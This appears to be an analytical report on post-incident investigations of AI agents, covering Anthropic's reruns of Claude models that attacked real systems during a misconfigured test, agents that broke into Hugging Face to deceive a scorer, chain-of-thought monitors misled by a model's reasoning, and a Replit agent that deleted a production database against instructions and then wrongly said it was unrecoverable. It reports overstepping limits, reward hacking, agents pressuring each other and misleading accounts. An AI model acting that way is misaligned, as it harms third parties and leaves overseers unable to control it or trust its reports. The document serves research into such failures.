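Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88% of its answers. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%. The decline is harder to excuse because the evidence that the internet was real had grown in the meantime.

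Anthropic then tested whether the model continued the attack only because it believed it was in a simulation. It restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and added evidence, such as genuine certificate details, that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If suspecting that the target was real had been enough to restrain the model, the second share should have fallen.

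The model did behave differently when Anthropic added a stronger statement, saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The false belief therefore affected its behavior, but the model needed near certainty that its target was real before it would stop. The misconfigured test revealed a disposition, which is how much risk to other people the model accepts when it is unsure.

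The model's own earlier actions also influenced it. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the most recent text in its context. If the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic suspects this tendency to continue contributed to the biased reasoning. The tendency also means reruns from the middle of an attack may overstate how readily the model would start one.

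The other two models look different in the light of similar reruns, as the table shows.

| Model | During the incident | In Anthropic's reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, assumed it was in scope and continued | Attacked much less often when clues suggested it had no authorisation |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that its target might be real, then dismissed the idea | Continued despite strong signs, but not after an explicit statement |
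| Internal research model | Realised that its target was real and stopped | Continued the attack in most cases |

A false belief about authorisation explains much of what Opus 4.7 did, although the model almost never checked that belief. In July, Anthropic was reassured that the research model had stopped in the real incident. The result for that model removes most of this reassurance, and Anthropic now writes that the model may have stopped by luck.

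Anthropic still maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This could be true even if the models' dispositions also helped cause the incidents.

### Comparing models and situations

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise, based on the Mythos 5 incident, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Since the situation was the same for all three, the difference must come from the models. The newer models' 30% rate also suggests that an exercise with no permitted solution is risky for more than one model.

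However, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The exercise therefore cannot show whether these models are reckless or would behave better outside a simulation. Anthropic itself is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

It is also useful to compare one model's behaviour in different situations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in AISI's testing, where AISI had deliberately given it access. An accidental connection therefore cannot fully explain the model's behaviour. But that was another cybersecurity test without the usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence about ordinary office work. In its September assessment, Anthropic argues that such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude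 to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic reports milder examples from other kinds of work. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices after earlier calling the practice unethical. To look for such behaviour more systematically, Anthropic (2026) ran controlled simulations on models from six developers. Unlike incidents, controlled tests can hold the situation fixed, but their designers choose situations likely to cause trouble.

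None of this explains how Mythos 5 acquired its tendencies. Anthropic searched the model's training data and found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. But this reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests the training did not directly reward it. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct made the biased reasoning rarer.

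### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

Hugging Face at first thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* attributes the same explanation to OpenAI's first announcement. This explanation was a sensible inference from the files the agents had taken.

Wijk and colleagues had the agents' reasoning text and reached a different conclusion. They used AI analysts to examine 100 agents from the hour when the most joined the attack, and to tag every motive each agent expressed. The analysts tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work, or access to it, but also tagged 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions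 or other agents' attempts for about 30%.

Hugging Face's explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The division between the motives is also uncertain, because the investigators had no time to check the tags closely. An agent could also want another agent's records in order to learn how the scorer had marked them, and it would steal the same files with either motive.

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely because of a mistaken belief about the scorer that no outsider could have guessed. They had worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into their targets. But after reading the paper that describes the test, they expected the scorer to search their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended vulnerability, so they looked for ways to deceive it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and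 the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The impossible tasks mentioned earlier also contributed. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

Other agents added pressure. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. One agent had agreed to shut down its own target as an experiment, then hesitated because doing so would almost certainly make it fail its task. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the hesitant agent was already disqualified and that the result could help hundreds of others. The hesitant agent's reasoning text suggests that it then shut down the target.

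Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that a task's designers did not intend. It explains why the agents searched for a cheat, but it does not easily explain why some gave up their own chances so that others could cheat. Some of these volunteers thought they had little left to lose. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that training explains the sacrifices, pressure from other agents worked because the agents were disposed to collaborate.

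OpenAI calls the research model a "highly-persistent internal model", which describes a disposition. Persistence could explain why agents kept working for days on tasks they considered impossible, but the name does not establish how persistent the model was or where the trait came from. OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from the investigators' published report. Persistence specific to that model would also not explain why agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack.

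Unlike Mythos 5, these agents did not argue that their target was simulated. Their instructions told them to use only the intended vulnerability, and one agent wrote that the user had authorised attacks on the target server but not on Hugging Face. The investigators searched 10 to 30 transcripts for acknowledgements that such behaviour was unintended, and often found them. By the definition given earlier, the agents' behaviour was misalignment rather than a mistake, even though a false belief and an impossible task had made it more likely.

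A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and decided not to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. Agents running on the same model with similar tasks could therefore make different choices. A disposition is better described by how often the model acts a certain way than as a rule it always follows.

### Does the reasoning text give the real reasons?

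Both investigations relied heavily on the chain of thought. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the action. But the action may also depend on factors that don't appear in the text.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning alone would have missed the cause of most of these answers.

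It can also be a mistake to accept a model's stated reason, because that reason may have had little effect on its action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Macar and colleagues on models that blackmailed people. The models sometimes wrote about self-preservation, but those sentences had a negligible effect on how often they blackmailed. Similarly, in the 2026 reruns of Mythos 5, evidence that the internet was real greatly changed what the model wrote about its target but barely changed what it did.

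A model's reasoning can also mislead whoever checks it. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read the chain of thought would have caught its incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic also looked for signs of Mythos 5's beliefs in its internal activations. One tool translates activations into a written description, and another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word. The results weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. But the first tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and the second tool only scores single words. Anthropic still trusts these tools less than the model's reasoning text and its answers to questions, mainly because researchers have less experience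 interpreting the tools' output.

The reasoning text is most valuable as a source of explanations to test. Without it, investigators might never have thought of a scorer that reads transcripts. The text is also worth taking seriously in this incident because the agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not see their reasoning, so they had no obvious motive to disguise it. Their actions also fit what they wrote. They developed ways to fake transcript entries, which would be useless against a scorer that checked only the flag. Some set up scripts to report on the scorer after they had submitted their work, although the results could help only other agents.

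By contrast, Mythos 5's actions fit poorly with its stated belief. It looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could register an email address, and Anthropic considers such steps unlikely to be part of an exercise. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

### Explanations given afterwards

An explanation an agent gives after acting is a different kind of evidence, because it played no part in producing the action. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, despite instructions to make no changes. When Lemkin asked why, the agent wrote that it had panicked when the database appeared to be empty. It also told him that he could not undo the deletion, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

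The model behind such an answer reads the conversation so far, including the question, and generates a plausible reply. It may have no better access to the causes of the deletion than a person reading the same transcript. People often say they panicked after a serious mistake, so a model trained on human writing could give that explanation whatever had happened. Replit's logs could not confirm panic, but they could show whether the agent's queries had returned empty results. Rerunning the agent with normal results could then show whether the empty ones made a difference.

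Anthropic's experiments show how unstable these answers can be. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when they described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When the model admitted some risk, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that its environment was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered this to 2% or less when challenged. The challenge gave it a reason to defend its decision but no new evidence about the target.

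A model's confessions need the same caution. The internal research model was willing to acknowledge that its reasoning had been biased, but a model that tends to agree with its questioner might say so whether or not it was true. The model's earlier interpretation of its own tests gave Anthropic better evidence of bias, because most of those tests indicated that the internet was real.

### Investigating dispositions after an incident

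In late July 2026, METR proposed a procedure for answering these questions. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to systematically record incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

Investigators would describe the behaviour, including which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, and how the models' reasoning developed. They would ask whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the origin of the behaviour in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

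Investigators cannot answer all of this from transcripts alone. METR therefore asks for permission to interview staff, search the training data for similar behaviour, and run the models involved to try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. For a more thorough investigation, a developer could remove part of the training data and measure the effect on the model. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

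Testing a model in different situations can show where a tendency ends. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that changing its instructions rarely stopped the cheating. Most of it disappeared when the model had to play against a person, and the researchers would have been more worried if it had continued. If OpenAI restored access to the research model that attacked Hugging Face, comparable tests could vary whether the task was possible, whether the prompt explained the scoring, and whether other agents were present.

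The Hugging Face investigation was much narrower. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. Wijk and colleagues write that the first six resemble questions in METR's proposal and that OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The agreement left out three topics from the proposal, so the investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. All three concern the model's dispositions, while the question OpenAI added concerns the situation. The investigators could therefore explain in detail what led these agents to attack during one week in July, but not how the same model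 would behave elsewhere.

METR's investigation of the Claude incidents may be able to go further. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In July, when the review was still under discussion, Anthropic said it would also let METR run the models involved. With that access, METR could give all of them the same exercise, with and without a permitted solution, and so test the combinations of model and situation that did not occur in the incidents.
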